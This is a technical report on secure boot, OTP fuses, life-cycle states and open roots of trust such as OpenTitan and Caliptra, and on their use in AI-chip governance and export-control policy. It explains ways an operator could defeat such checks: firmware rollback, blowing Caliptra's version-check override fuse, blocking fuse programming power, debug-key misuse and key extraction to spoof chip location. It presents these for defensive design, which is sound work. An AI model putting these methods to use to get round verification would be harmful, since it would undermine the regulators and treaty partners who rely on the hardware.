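# Secure boot, one-time programmable memory and open roots of trust in hardware for AI governance

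## Background: firmware that a chip's owner must not be able to change

Secure boot is a start-up process in which a chip checks each piece of its code before running it. It protects firmware, the low-level code that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, and it usually relies on one-time programmable memory, whose bits can change once and never change back. Phones, laptops and servers have used these mechanisms for years to keep malicious code out. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would use the same mechanisms to make AI chips report how their owners use them, or to limit that use. Governance hardware is a chip or module that reports or limits use on behalf of someone other than the owner.

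The operator, the party that owns or runs the chips, keeps them in its own building. The verifier, which may be a regulator, treaty partner or auditor, is elsewhere and has to rely on what the hardware reports or enforces. If the operator can install firmware that reports falsely, or go back to an old version that lacks a restriction, the reports become worthless and the verifier may never notice.

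### Hashes, signatures and the root of trust

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. A chip can therefore check many megabytes of firmware by storing only a 256-bit hash.

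A stored hash of the firmware would rule out updates, since every new version has a different hash. Digital signatures allow updates. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and puts the matching public key, or a hash of it, into the chip. For each release, the manufacturer hashes the firmware and signs the hash with the private key. The chip uses the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed the firmware and that it has not changed since.

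A valid signature shows who approved the firmware but not whether the firmware is free of flaws, and it remains valid after someone finds one. In a rollback attack, an operator deliberately loads an old, flawed version whose signature is still valid. To stop this, the chip must store a record of which versions to refuse.

An attacker could also alter the code that checks the signature. Earlier code could check that code in turn, but the chain of checks has to start somewhere. It starts at the root of trust, the part of the chip that everyone has to assume behaves correctly because nothing runs before it. This normally includes the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, which the manufacturer builds into the silicon and nobody can update afterwards. Many chips also hold their own private key, which they use to sign statements, called attestations, about their identity, firmware and security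 settings.

### The owner as attacker

Secure boot on a company's own server protects the owner from outsiders who break in over the network or briefly handle the machine in a warehouse, and the owner wants to know about any failed check. With governance hardware, the owner may be the attacker. That owner controls the chip's power supply, cooling and network connection, can work on it for months without interruption, and can afford to ruin a few chips while learning how to break into the rest.

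*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that some consumer products already restrict their owners. iPhones refuse unauthorised apps, and many online games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. But the report cautions that commercial designs of this kind do not usually aim to stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. Attackers would also have reason to spend far more on freeing a whole data centre from restrictions than on hacking a phone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the largest data centres under construction in the billions of dollars and calls for protection against attackers up to and including states.

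How much protection is enough depends on the operator, and CNAS distinguishes three settings:

- **Minimally adversarial.** Operators have little reason to cheat, or little ability to. The security features already on commercial chips may be adequate if the manufacturer keeps patching them against cheap attacks, mostly in software.
- **Covertly adversarial.** Operators would cheat if they could hide it, as a large company or a party to a treaty might. The hardware has to be tamper-evident, so that any attempt leaves a mark the operator cannot remove, and inspectors have to come and look for the mark.
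- **Openly adversarial.** Operators do not mind being caught. A smuggler is in this position, and so is a state that has walked out of an agreement. Evidence of tampering deters nobody here, and the chip must either withstand the attack or stop working.

CNAS regards tamper evidence as a fairly feasible next step and full tamper-proofing as later work. It estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security. One difficulty is that an owner's behavior can change faster than its chips are replaced. A treaty partner that hides its violations this year may stop hiding them next year while still using the same hardware.

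### The operator's fear

Someone else could also hide something in firmware that an operator cannot change. The standard precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed and the government introduced in 1993. The government kept copies of the keys in escrow so that it could decrypt the traffic, which alarmed the chip's intended users. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while preventing the government from decrypting their traffic. They could forge the data field that identified the escrowed key, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it.

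The same suspicion arose about AI chips in the summer of 2025. The Chinese government summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI, over American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in its H20 chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls. China's internet regulator demanded documents about what it said was a backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

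Nvidia replied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hostile actors would find and exploit, and a permanent flaw that the user cannot control. It accepted optional software that the customer knows about and agrees to.

The single point of failure is a serious concern, because anyone who stole the key that signs firmware or licences could disable thousands of chips. The complaint about secrecy has less force against the governance proposals, because CNAS and others reject hidden monitoring and want the operator to know exactly what the chip will do. But a Chinese data centre would still have good reason to fear an off-switch in American hands, even one it knew about. American industry has a related commercial worry. Transformer's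 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the argument that foreign governments may come to distrust tracked chips and turn away from US technology.

The verifier needs firmware that the operator cannot alter, and the operator needs assurance about what that firmware contains. Locking the chip more tightly helps the verifier but leaves the operator worse off. This is why open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose roots of trust anyone can inspect, appear often in the governance literature.

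### Proposals that rest on locked firmware

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. It can certify a claim such as "this model was trained with less than X operations" without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about the model. Parties ranging from the operator to a group of states could also give it rules to enforce.

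This design relies mostly on firmware. The guarantee processor could require regular updates (Petrie and colleagues give the example of every three months) and block the AI chip if one does not arrive. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, a circuit wipes the private keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The designers keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which answers part of Nvidia's objection. They want the whole design to be open and auditable, with a supply chain that all parties can monitor, so that it satisfies states that distrust each other. They are confident that some variant is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

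Under offline licensing, a chip performs its restricted operations only while it holds a valid licence. A regulator signs the licence, and the operator can load it from a physical drive without an internet connection. An operator who could install firmware that lacks the licence check could run the restricted operations without a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the off-switch into the chip itself, using standard circuit components.

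Location verification checks only where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within a distance of *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of 10 milliseconds means at most 1,500 kilometres. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer unless they extract the private key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone with that key can answer from a computer near the server while the chip is on another continent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name protection of this key as the main security issue.

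Their report, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, is the broadest catalogue of such mechanisms, and they assume in it that states will try to cheat. They call firmware rollback protection critical to any firmware-based regulation that changes over time. Without it, operators could reinstall old firmware and go back to the rules it enforced. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU released in 2022, appears to have the feature, but Scher and Thiergart think the implementation is probably too weak for this purpose and that new chips could be needed. Their estimates for related entries are as follows.

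| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time to design and implement |
|---|---|---|
| Unique, verifiable chip identity | High | 1–3 years |
| Location by timed replies | High | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Firmware-based licences on current chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably produce the missing innovation in a year. These figures are optimistic because they assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the two have low confidence in most of them. They think licences on current chips are very unlikely to withstand attack by a state unless cameras or similar measures monitor the hardware.

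A later MIRI working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes a system that does not need a chip both sides trust and could in principle use off-the-shelf components. It does require physical access, because guards and inspectors have to make sure that the devices are correctly installed and wired.

### Policy in December 2026

American legislation has so far concentrated on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether anyone has diverted them illegally. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the mechanism could be physical or enabled by software, firmware or hardware, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. The Commerce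 Department would choose among the options and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, which would give a smuggler time to move things. More important for firmware, a regulator could satisfy this text without changing anything on the chip.

People disagree about whether chipmakers could do more. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. On 12 November MIT Technology Review published an interview, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. This is Foster's recollection; Nvidia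 put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. He described a similar idea to Reuters in 2025, when he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from booting.

As of 9 December the Chip Security Act was not law, but it was attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December to attach the act and two other chip-export bills. The House bill now includes all three, and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Congress is on track to pass the controls within days. Both chambers released their versions of the defence bill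 on 8 December, and *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) notes that they still differ.

On 30 November Nvidia announced, on its own initiative, that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free managed service, also available as an open-source project, that monitors GPUs' health and cryptographically checks their integrity. Before the tool's release, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the location feature would be an optional update that used the GPUs'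 confidential computing functions, which protect data during processing and support attestation.

Fleet Intelligence therefore relies partly on hardware, but it is still monitoring software that an operator chooses, or agrees under commercial pressure, to run. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, so a GPU should keep working if its operator deletes the software. The verifier would see that the chip had stopped reporting, which is useful if the customer has a reputation to protect, but it would not learn where the chip had gone and could not stop it from running.

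A guarantee rooted in hardware relies instead on a chip that starts only with approved firmware. That firmware will not run restricted work unless the required check succeeds, so an operator has to defeat the chip itself to escape the check. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, argues that there are many low-cost ways to undermine monitoring that is not rooted in hardware. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would accept either approach.

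## One-time programmable memory: how a bit is fixed and what is stored

Secure boot depends on a few facts that the chip must retain whenever it loses power, such as which public key to trust and which old firmware to refuse. Designers store these in one-time programmable (OTP) memory because anyone who gains control of flash memory can erase and rewrite it. Chips made on the most advanced processes, as AI chips are, may also lack on-board flash, according to OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching*. Engineers often call each OTP bit a fuse, whichever technology stores it.

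### eFuses and antifuses

An eFuse starts as a narrow conducting strip of metal, or of polysilicon with a metal-rich coating, in series with a large transistor. To program it, the chip switches the transistor on and sends roughly ten milliamps through the strip for some microseconds. The strip is so thin that the moving electrons push metal atoms along it, an effect called electromigration, and leave a gap or a depleted stretch that nothing on the chip can reverse. Resistance rises from around a hundred ohms to many thousands, a difference that a sensing circuit can easily detect.

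An antifuse starts as an insulator, usually the oxide layer, one or two nanometres thick, under the gate of an ordinary transistor. A voltage several times higher than the chip's normal supply creates defects in the oxide until they line up into a conducting path. The path is permanent, and a sensing circuit detects the small current that leaks through it.

| | eFuse | Antifuse |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | About 10 milliamps at a few volts or less | About 4–6 volts, with much less current |
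| Area per bit | Large, because the transistor must carry the current | Often several times smaller |
| Typical defect | A half-opened link whose resistance may drift | A breakdown too weak to read reliably |
| Advanced processes | Available, mostly with metal links | Available, since standard transistors suffice |
| Visibility of stored bits | An electron microscope can often show the gap once the layers above are gone | Damage a few nanometres wide, which is much harder to see |

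These figures are typical and vary between manufacturers. The difference in visibility matters most for secrets, but antifuses do not fully hide them, since researchers have read antifuses with more specialised imaging. Visibility hardly matters for a public key or a version number, which are not secret.

Both technologies need a burst of power to write a bit, which normal operation does not require. If that power comes from a separate supply pin, an operator who controls the circuit board can hold the pin low, and the fuse stays blank. Firmware that blows a fuse to record something against the operator's interests therefore has to read the fuse back to confirm the write before continuing.

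The American standards agency NIST used to classify these memories by technology, as chemical, electrical or mechanical, in its guidance on FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, an April 2026 revision instead distinguishes memories that can be programmed only once from those that can be programmed many times. It also expands the rules on what evidence a vendor must supply.

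### A 0 can still become a 1

In OpenTitan, a blank fuse reads as 0 and a programmed one as 1. In the antifuse memory of Ameba AIoT chips, each bit starts at 1 and can only change to 0. In both cases, a programmed bit physically cannot be changed back, but anyone who can reach the programming circuit can still program a blank one.

Fuses suit version counters because setting more bits can only raise the stored number. For example, if four fuses hold the binary number 0101, or 5, setting more bits can change it only to 7, 13 or 15.

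A stored key hash also resists tampering. To make the chip accept a different key, an attacker must find one whose hash has a 1 everywhere the stored hash does, and can then program the remaining bits to match. About half the bits of a hash are 1s, so for a 256-bit hash this takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts. That is far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ needed to match the hash exactly, but still infeasible.

An empty slot for a second key hash is much weaker, because it is all zeros and an attacker can write any hash into it. The security of a single-bit setting depends on how the designer encoded it. If a 1 means "debugging disabled", an attacker can only make the chip stricter. But Caliptra, which is meant for data-centre chips, has a one-bit fuse that switches off the check on firmware versions when set, according to the ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. An operator who could blow that fuse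 could load old firmware for the rest of the chip's life.

Designers can guard against further programming in several ways. The simplest is a write lock, an additional fuse or group of fuses that makes the memory's controller reject further programming of a region. The lock is permanent because nobody can clear the lock fuse. However, the controller's logic enforces the lock, and the fuses in the locked region remain physically programmable.

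Another solution is to store each bit together with its complement, so that 01 means "no" and 10 means "yes". Changing one value to the other requires clearing a bit, so an attacker who can only set bits will produce 11, an invalid value that the chip can treat as tampering. OpenTitan applies the same idea to some internal control wires, where 0101 means on, 1010 means off and every other pattern is invalid.

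Error correction also helps, though designers add it mainly for reliability. OpenTitan's life-cycle fuses have six check bits for every 16-bit word, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. Changing a single data bit from 0 to 1 therefore has no effect, because the circuit corrects it. The check bits also complicate legitimate updates. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* warns against ever writing the same word twice, since the new check bits may conflict with the old ones and leave the device unusable. An attacker who can write the data and check bits directly can still turn some valid words into other valid words by adding 1s, so error correction cannot replace the lock.

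### How OpenTitan lays out its fuses

OpenTitan's one-time programmable memory combines an open-source controller with a proprietary memory block that the chip's manufacturer licenses or builds. The controller handles access rights, locks and integrity checks. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* makes the memory block responsible for storage, error correction, and resistance to probing, imaging and fault injection. A verifier can therefore read the source code for the access rules, but has to take the physical protection of the bits on trust or test it on finished chips.

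The default memory has 1,024 words of 16 bits, or two kilobytes. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the controller lists eleven partitions.

| Partition | Contents | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| VENDOR_TEST | Practice area for testing fuse programming in the factory | Lockable |
| CREATOR_SW_CFG | Calibration data and boot settings | Lockable |
| OWNER_SW_CFG | Settings that change how the boot ROM behaves, including after a failed check | Lockable |
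| ROT_CREATOR_AUTH_CODESIGN | Eight public keys for checking firmware, four of them designed to resist quantum computers | Locked in the factory |
| ROT_CREATOR_AUTH_STATE | Whether each key is blank, enabled or disabled | Open to updates in the field |
| HW_CFG0 and HW_CFG1 | Device identifier, manufacturing state and hardware feature switches | Lockable |
| SECRET0 | Tokens that unlock factory testing | Scrambled, lockable |
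| SECRET1 | Keys that scramble working memory and flash | Scrambled, lockable |
| SECRET2 | Repair token and root key | Scrambled, lockable |
| LIFE_CYCLE | Life-cycle state and a count of attempts to change it | Never locked; only one hardware block can write it |

OpenTitan combines the lock with an integrity check. When software has finished with a partition, it has a digest of the contents programmed at the partition's end. Once that digest is nonzero, the controller blocks further writes and, in a secret partition, also blocks software from reading the contents. The digest always remains readable, so the factory can confirm that the lock worked and scrap the chip if it did not.

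The hardware computes the digest with PRESENT, a small block cipher that encrypts 64 bits at a time. It cuts the contents into 128-bit pieces *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, starts from a fixed value *h*₀, and for each piece calculates

*h*ᵢ = E(*m*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁) ⊕ *h*ᵢ₋₁

where E encrypts the previous value using the piece as the key, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. A last encryption with another constant finishes the job. The result is only 64 bits, much shorter than the hashes that protect firmware. But it sits in fuses as well, so an attacker who adds bits to the contents cannot freely rewrite the digest to match.

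When the chip powers on, the controller copies the partitions that control hardware into registers, and the rest of the chip uses these copies. Disturbing the registers would therefore have the same effect as changing the fuses. To detect this, the controller recomputes the digests at semi-random intervals and also compares the registers with the fuses. It outputs safe default values until the first checks pass, and again if any later check fails. The default for an access permission is "no access", so that a glitch that blanks the memory does not grant access.

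Scrambling is the weakest part of the scheme. The controller scrambles secret partitions with the PRESENT cipher before storing them, but it needs a key to unscramble them at start-up and has nowhere to store a different key for each chip. Every chip of the same design therefore has the same keys built into its circuitry. Someone who reverse-engineers the circuit once can unscramble the secret partitions of any chip of that design, provided they can read its fuses.

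### What the fuses hold

Caliptra's fuse map shows in more detail what is stored. The sizes below come mainly from the Caliptra ROM specification, and the stages come from CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*.

| Purpose | Content | Bits | Programmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whose firmware to accept | Hashes of the manufacturer's public keys | 384 in each of 16 slots | In manufacturing |
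| Withdrawing a key | One mask for each type of key | 4 or 32 | In the field |
| Refusing old firmware | Security version number | 128 | In the field |
| Proving identity | Seed for a device secret | 512 | In manufacturing |
| Renewing that identity | Extra random data | 256 | In the field |
| Controlling debug access | Hashes of keys that can open the debug port | 384 in each of 8 slots | In manufacturing |
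| Turning off version checks | A single override bit | 1 | In manufacturing |

The last column matters to a verifier because a partition that is meant to change in the field has to stay open to writes. The override bit is in a partition that the factory fills, so the factory can lock that partition before the chip ships. The guide describes such locks, but following the guide is not a condition of using the Caliptra name, so a verifier would have to check the lock on real chips.

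Fuses can also hold code. The version of OpenTitan designed to be built into larger chips has a second boot ROM for start-up steps specific to each chip, and the manufacturer can patch up to 32 places in it by programming signed replacement instructions into fuses. The first boot ROM checks the signature and cannot be patched. This is a sensible repair method where there is no flash, but it means the second ROM's behavior can change after it leaves the factory. A verifier therefore needs to know which patches the chip holds and who can sign new ones, as well as what the original ROM contains.

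### Life-cycle states and the debug port

The factory needs access to a chip's internals to test it, but that access should be blocked before the chip reaches a customer. Engineers test the chip through a port, commonly JTAG, that lets them stop the processor, read and change its memory, and resume it. A related feature, scan testing, links the chip's internal storage cells into a chain so that test equipment can shift their contents out and new values in.

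If this access stays open, secure boot gives no protection. An attacker can let the chip verify genuine firmware and then replace it in memory, or change the result of the check while it runs. Scan access can also expose secret keys, which an ordinary computer could use to impersonate the chip. A later signature check cannot fix this, because the attacker can alter that check too.

OpenTitan controls this access through life-cycle states, which OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* defines:

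- RAW is the blank chip, which does nothing except wait for an unlocking token.
- In TEST_UNLOCKED the processor runs and all test and debug functions work. The factory can alternate it with TEST_LOCKED, which protects chips in transit between sites.
- DEV is for developing software and keeps processor debugging open.
- PROD is the normal state for customers, with debug and test functions off.
- PROD_END works in the same way but rules out any later return for repair.
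- RMA, for "return material authorization", reopens everything so that the manufacturer can examine a faulty chip.
- SCRAP disables the chip for good.

The order of the states comes from how the fuses encode them. Each state is a pattern of 20 words, and each word can take six values in a fixed sequence: blank, A, B, K, L, and all ones. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the life-cycle controller, each middle step keeps every set bit of the previous value and sets four more, counting the check bits. A word can move forward through the sequence but not back.

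Word 12, for example, holds B in PROD, K in RMA and L in PROD_END. A chip in PROD can move to RMA by adding bits, but a chip in PROD_END cannot, because word 12 would have to lose four bits that are already set. A chip in PROD cannot return to testing either, because changing word 0 from B back to A would also mean clearing bits. Any pattern outside the table counts as INVALID and makes the chip unusable, so an operator who experiments with extra fuses will mostly destroy hardware. SCRAP is all ones, so a chip can reach it from every working state.

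The transitions that the fuses permit usually require a token. The token for moving from PROD to RMA is a 128-bit number that the manufacturer can make different for every chip, and the fuses hold only a scrambled hash of it. The controller adds one to a counter before it checks a guess, so an attacker cannot avoid the count by cutting the power after a wrong guess. After a total of 24 attempts and transitions, the chip stays in its current state permanently.

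The manufacturer holds the repair token, so the design must limit how the manufacturer can use it. The hardware erases the owner's data in flash before the chip enters RMA. It also uses the life-cycle state to calculate the chip's keys, so a chip in RMA has different keys than it had in production and cannot pass for a working one. This protects verifiers as well as owners. But RMA reopens scan testing, and OpenTitan's documentation warns in its discussion of the test states that scan access can get around limits on reading secrets. A verifier who suspects that the manufacturer might help the operator would do better to insist on PROD_END and accept that nobody can diagnose failed chips.

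SCRAP requires neither a token nor the owner's consent. Anyone who controls the right software on the chip, or has access to its life-cycle port, can use SCRAP to destroy the chip. This is close to the kill switch that Nvidia says its GPUs should not have, although an attacker must first gain that control or access.

OpenTitan's designers decided against temporary debug access in production, reasoning that an outsider could take over the device without the processor detecting it. Caliptra allows such access. The chip sends its identifier and a 48-byte random challenge, and opens the debug port if the reply carries a valid signature from one of the debug keys recorded in its fuses. Caliptra supports up to eight levels of access. The plans for the built-in version of OpenTitan also include an authenticated exchange for debugging in production. Data-centre companies have good reason to want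 debug access when an expensive chip malfunctions. For governance, though, this access makes the debug keys as sensitive as the keys that sign firmware, because an operator who holds one can get past the checks without attacking the chip.

### Destroying secrets that nobody can erase

Whoever buys or salvages a chip after it leaves service should not be able to recover its secrets. FIPS 140-3 requires the chip to overwrite them, along with any checksums that could reveal something about them, to treat the overwritten values as inaccessible, and to indicate when it has finished. Bits in OTP memory cannot return to zero, but the chip can overwrite a secret there by blowing every remaining fuse, which leaves all ones whatever the secret was.

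ZeroRISC, a company that develops OpenTitan commercially, added this function in 2025 with the chip designer Rivos. ZeroRISC's *Tidying Up* explains that blowing fuses takes a lot of charge, so the chip has to do it one word at a time, and power may fail halfway. Each erasable partition therefore ends in a 64-bit marker, which the software sets first. If the power then fails, the chip finds the marker at the next start and does not use the half-destroyed secret. If the software set the marker last, the chip might treat the damaged partition as good.

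A few fuses never blow because of manufacturing defects. ZeroRISC therefore lets the designer choose how many set bits count as a completed marker, and gives the example of more than 90%, or at least 58 of the 64. The same defects reveal some of the secret, since any bit that still reads 0 must have been 0 all along. This matters little in practice, because even if a tenth of the fuses were stuck, someone reading a 512-bit secret afterwards would learn about 51 of its bits and still have to guess the other 461.

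Caliptra has had a zeroization command since version 2.1. Caliptra's *Zeroization Programmer's Guide* explains that the command sets the check bits as well as the data, because all-ones data could otherwise require a check bit to return to 0. The command also works on locked partitions, since otherwise the secrets in them could never be erased. When designers build the chip, they choose which partitions the command can reach, and only the life-cycle partition is always exempt. They need to choose carefully, because a command that could reach the partition with Caliptra's version-check override could in principle set the override too.

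FlexHEG's tamper response wipes keys when sensors detect an intrusion. This is harder than planned retirement because an attacker may cut the power first. If the keys are in fuses, the enclosure has to store enough energy to blow the fuses word by word.

A verifier may also want evidence that a retired chip destroyed its keys, since otherwise an operator could report it as scrapped and keep using it. ZeroRISC's command returns the number of fuses that blew, which is useful only if the verifier trusts the software that reports it. Microchip's *Zeroization Flow* describes a stronger method for a chip with other kinds of non-volatile memory. After wiping and checking itself, the chip answers a fresh challenge with a certificate, so an operator cannot reuse an answer from another device or an earlier date.

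## The secure boot chain, from reset to running firmware

The key hashes and settings in a chip's fuses take effect only when code reads them and acts on them, which happens at every start. OpenTitan's standalone chip, Earl Grey, is a good example because its boot code is public. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, no unauthorised code should run before start-up reaches the owner's code. The chip starts up in stages, each of which checks the next.

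| Stage | Location | Who approves it | Can it change after manufacture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Built into the silicon | The manufacturer, by building it in | No |
| ROM extension | Flash or similar memory | The manufacturer, by signature | Yes, with a new signature |
| Owner's bootloader | Flash or similar memory | The owner, by signature | Yes, with a new signature |
| Operating system and applications | Flash or similar memory | The owner | Yes |

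Nobody can repair the boot ROM, so OpenTitan's developers keep it as small as they can and put everything that might need fixing in the ROM extension.

### What the boot ROM does first

When the chip comes out of reset, the hardware allows the processor to execute instructions only from the boot ROM. The processor can read flash memory but cannot run code from it. The ROM clears the processor's registers, turns on the scrambling of working memory, and reads a series of settings from OTP memory. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Specification* lists these settings in order, including calibration values for the analogue circuits, the time limit for a watchdog timer that resets the chip if start-up hangs, and the response to each kind of hardware alarm.

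The ROM also reads the voltage on a few external pins. One combination selects a bootstrap mode, in which a connected device can write a new image into flash, unless an OTP setting forbids it. An operator controls those pins but should gain little from them. In Open Secura's *Pseudo-code for Mask ROM Secure Boot Process*, an early outline of the OpenTitan design, the chip restarts after loading and checks the new image like any other. However, the loading code handles untrusted data before any signature check, so a bug in it could be disastrous.

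Next, the ROM looks for the ROM extension, which has two slots in flash so that a failed update does not leave the chip without a working copy. The ROM tries the slot with the higher security version first. Each image begins with a manifest, a 1,024-byte header described in OpenTitan's *Manifest Format*. The manifest holds the signature, the public key, the version, the boundaries of the executable code and the address of the first instruction. The signature covers everything that follows it, including the rest of the manifest, so an attacker cannot keep the genuine code and change where execution starts.

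In simplified form, the check works like this:

```
for image in (slot with higher version, other slot):
    m = image.manifest
    if m is malformed or m.version < minimum_version:
        try next image
    limits = values read from this chip, as m.selector_bits direct
    digest = SHA256(limits + rest of signed region)
    for scheme in required_schemes:      # ECDSA, normally ML-DSA too
        key = key in OTP that matches m.public_key[scheme]
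        if key is missing, revoked or wrong for this life-cycle state:
            try next image
        if m.signature[scheme] does not verify with key and digest:
            try next image
    make image executable
    jump to m.entry_point
shut down
```

The ROM uses the public key in the manifest only to find the matching key in OTP memory. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* points out that an attacker can easily sign a malicious image with their own key and put the matching public key in the manifest. The life-cycle condition stops a customer's chip from accepting firmware that the manufacturer signed with a factory test key.

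The selector bits let the manufacturer restrict an image to particular chips or life-cycle states. The ROM enforces the restrictions by reading the real values from the hardware and hashing them as though they had been in the manifest, rather than comparing them one by one. If the chip does not match, the hash differs and the signature check fails. A manufacturer could use this to sign diagnostic firmware for a single faulty chip without creating a file that would unlock all the others.

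ECDSA is a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves, and ML-DSA-87 is a newer one designed to resist quantum computers. OpenTitan requires both signatures unless an OTP setting turns off the ML-DSA-87 check. The design has changed over time. The *Mask ROM Specification* still describes 3,072-bit RSA keys, and the boot ROM source code in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* pairs ECDSA with a different quantum-resistant scheme, SPHINCS+. A chip's ROM is fixed at manufacture, so the chip keeps the same signature scheme for life. A verifier therefore needs to know which ROM revision a chip contains, because the current documentation may describe a different one.

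The real code is longer than the outline above, mainly because it resists glitching by repeating its decisions and checking the signatures in random order. If neither slot passes, the ROM disables the cryptographic circuits, blocks access to flash, scrambles working memory and waits for the watchdog to reset the chip. It prints an error code, but an OTP setting can remove details that might help an attacker.

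### Locking the door behind each stage

The ROM extension checks the owner's bootloader in much the same way, but against the owner's keys. Before handing over control, it has to remove privileges that the owner's code should not have. It makes the manufacturer's regions of memory unwritable and advances the key-management circuit to its next state, after which nothing can use the manufacturer's keys until the chip restarts.

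The extension must also block the interface that programs fuses. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that the fuses recording each key's state have to stay writable so that the manufacturer can revoke a key. Without the block, malicious code in the owner's part of the chip could revoke the keys and stop the chip from ever starting again.

These locks are registers that, once set, cannot be changed until the next reset, unlike the permanent locks in OTP memory. The firmware therefore has to set them all again at each start, before the less trusted code runs. According to Open Secura's outline, once the ROM has begun to set locks, it cannot try the other slot without rebooting, because it may be unable to undo them.

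The owner's code sometimes legitimately needs the privileges it has lost, for example to raise the minimum version of its own bootloader. It then writes a request to a small memory that keeps its contents through a reset, and restarts the chip. During the next boot, the ROM extension reads the request while it still has access to the manufacturer's keys, and determines whether to carry it out.

For governance, the important boundary is between the extension and the owner's bootloader. OpenTitan's guarantee ends there by design, since the owner can sign any code that runs after that point. If the operator of an AI chip held the owner's keys, it could remove a usage limit from the bootloader. The limit therefore has to sit in a stage that the operator cannot sign. The locks also have to protect it while the chip runs, because secure boot checks the code only once, at the start.

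### One signature for many images

A large processor contains many small ones, each with its own firmware, and checking a separate signature for every image would slow the start. Caliptra avoids this by signing only a short header. The header contains a hash of a table of contents, and the table contains a hash of each image. In the ROM specification from CHIPS Alliance, the check runs as follows:

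1. The boot ROM hashes the lists of the manufacturer's keys that came with the firmware and compares the result with the hash in its fuses.
2. It checks that the keys in use are on those lists and that no fuse has revoked them.
3. It uses those keys to verify the manufacturer's signatures on the header, and then verifies the owner's signatures on the same header.
4. It hashes the table of contents and compares the result with the hash in the header.
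5. It hashes each image and compares the result with the hash in the table.

Changing one bit of an image changes its hash, so an attacker would have to alter the table to match. That changes the table's hash, so the attacker would have to alter the header too, and then the signatures no longer verify. The signed header is 156 bytes long, and each table entry is 104 bytes. Caliptra's own bundle has two images, but the ROM would check the same four signatures (two schemes each for the manufacturer and the owner) if the bundle had fifty. Each extra image adds one hash, which takes much less computation than a signature check.

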